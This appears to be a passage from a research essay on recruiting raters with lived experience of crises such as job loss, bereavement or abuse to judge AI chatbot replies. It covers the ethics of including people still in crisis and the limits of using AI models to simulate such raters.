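Gray and colleagues suggest replacing guaranteed payments with a prize draw to discourage fraud. A draw might suit a one-minute survey, but it is a poor way to pay people for difficult work. Since higher pay did not increase lying in the vaccine experiment, the developer can pay raters properly and use concealed screening to keep out impostors.

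### Whether to include people who are still in the situation

Vowels and colleagues excluded anyone who was still suicidal, in a violent relationship or misusing drugs or alcohol, and gave them a list of places to find help. This protected people at serious risk, but it also removed the raters most like someone who writes to a chatbot in the middle of a crisis. The remaining raters may be a poor substitute for them, because people currently affected were the most lenient judges in the experiments on compassion.

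The dilemma is less severe in some situations. Someone who lost a job last month can probably compare replies about job loss without much danger, and may be glad of the money. Someone who was widowed last month might find the task too painful, but could decide for themselves after reading an honest description of it. Excluding people who are suicidal or living with a violent partner seems right, because the possible harm is grave and a developer can't watch over a rater at home.

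In those cases, the developer could recruit people who were in danger fairly recently and are now safe, and compare their ratings with those of people whose crisis ended years ago. If the more recent group judges differently, people now in crisis might differ in the same direction. The developer could also invite users to rate a reply they have already received, once the immediate danger has passed. Showing a suicidal user two competing replies would be wrong, however good the resulting labels, because one might be worse and choosing between them would delay help.

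Exclusion also gives people a reason to lie. *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives* warns that people may conceal medical facts to stay eligible for a paid trial, which can endanger them. Similarly, a person in crisis who needs the money may say the crisis is over. Paying everyone the same for screening, and not announcing which answers lead to more work, would reduce the temptation to lie but not remove it.

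### AI models that play experienced raters

An AI model can't be distressed by reading about abuse in the way a survivor can, and it can rate thousands of replies overnight. A developer might therefore prompt a model to judge replies as if it were "a 52-year-old who lost her job yesterday and has no savings". No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have directly compared the choices of a model given such a history with those of people who had lived through the event.

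The related tests described earlier are discouraging. Demographic profiles did not make GPT-4o mini better at labelling sexism, and telling models that a disabled person lived in India rarely changed the ratings they gave. The best model in AttuneBench predicted which reply a participant preferred better than chance, but it could draw on a real conversation with that person, and a developer inventing a rater wouldn't have one. Newer models have since overtaken all of these and may do better.

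Simulated people also tend to be too agreeable. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which general-purpose models playing users were overly cooperative and idealised. A simulated widow who is grateful for any kind word would not help researchers find well-meant replies that hurt real widows. For their own test, Zhang and colleagues gave each simulated user a stable personality, memories and some initial resistance to being comforted. This may make the conversations more realistic, but it doesn't show that a real person with that history would like the same replies.

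Adding more simulated raters wouldn't help much, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If each simulated rater's scores had a correlation of 0.3 with the support seekers' scores and 0.9 with one another, the average of 100 simulated raters would have a correlation of only 0.32 with the seekers' scores, by the formula used earlier for averaging raters. A hundred real people who disagreed more with one another would do far better, even if each was no more accurate.

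In a fair test, researchers would give a model real raters' screening answers, including how long ago they lost their job and whether they have found another, and ask it to predict each rater's choices between replies. They should also run the model without those answers, to see whether the history improves its predictions, and ask another person with a similar history to predict the same choices. If the model did as well as that person, a developer could use it to extend a small set of human labels, while checking regularly that its predictions still matched people's choices.

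Until someone runs such a test, simulated raters are most useful for reducing the burden on real ones. A model can flag messages that describe violence in detail, and it can discard replies with obvious faults so that survivors use their ten judgments on replies that are hard to tell apart. However accurate it becomes, a model can't meet the demand for fair representation, because the people concerned would still have had no say.
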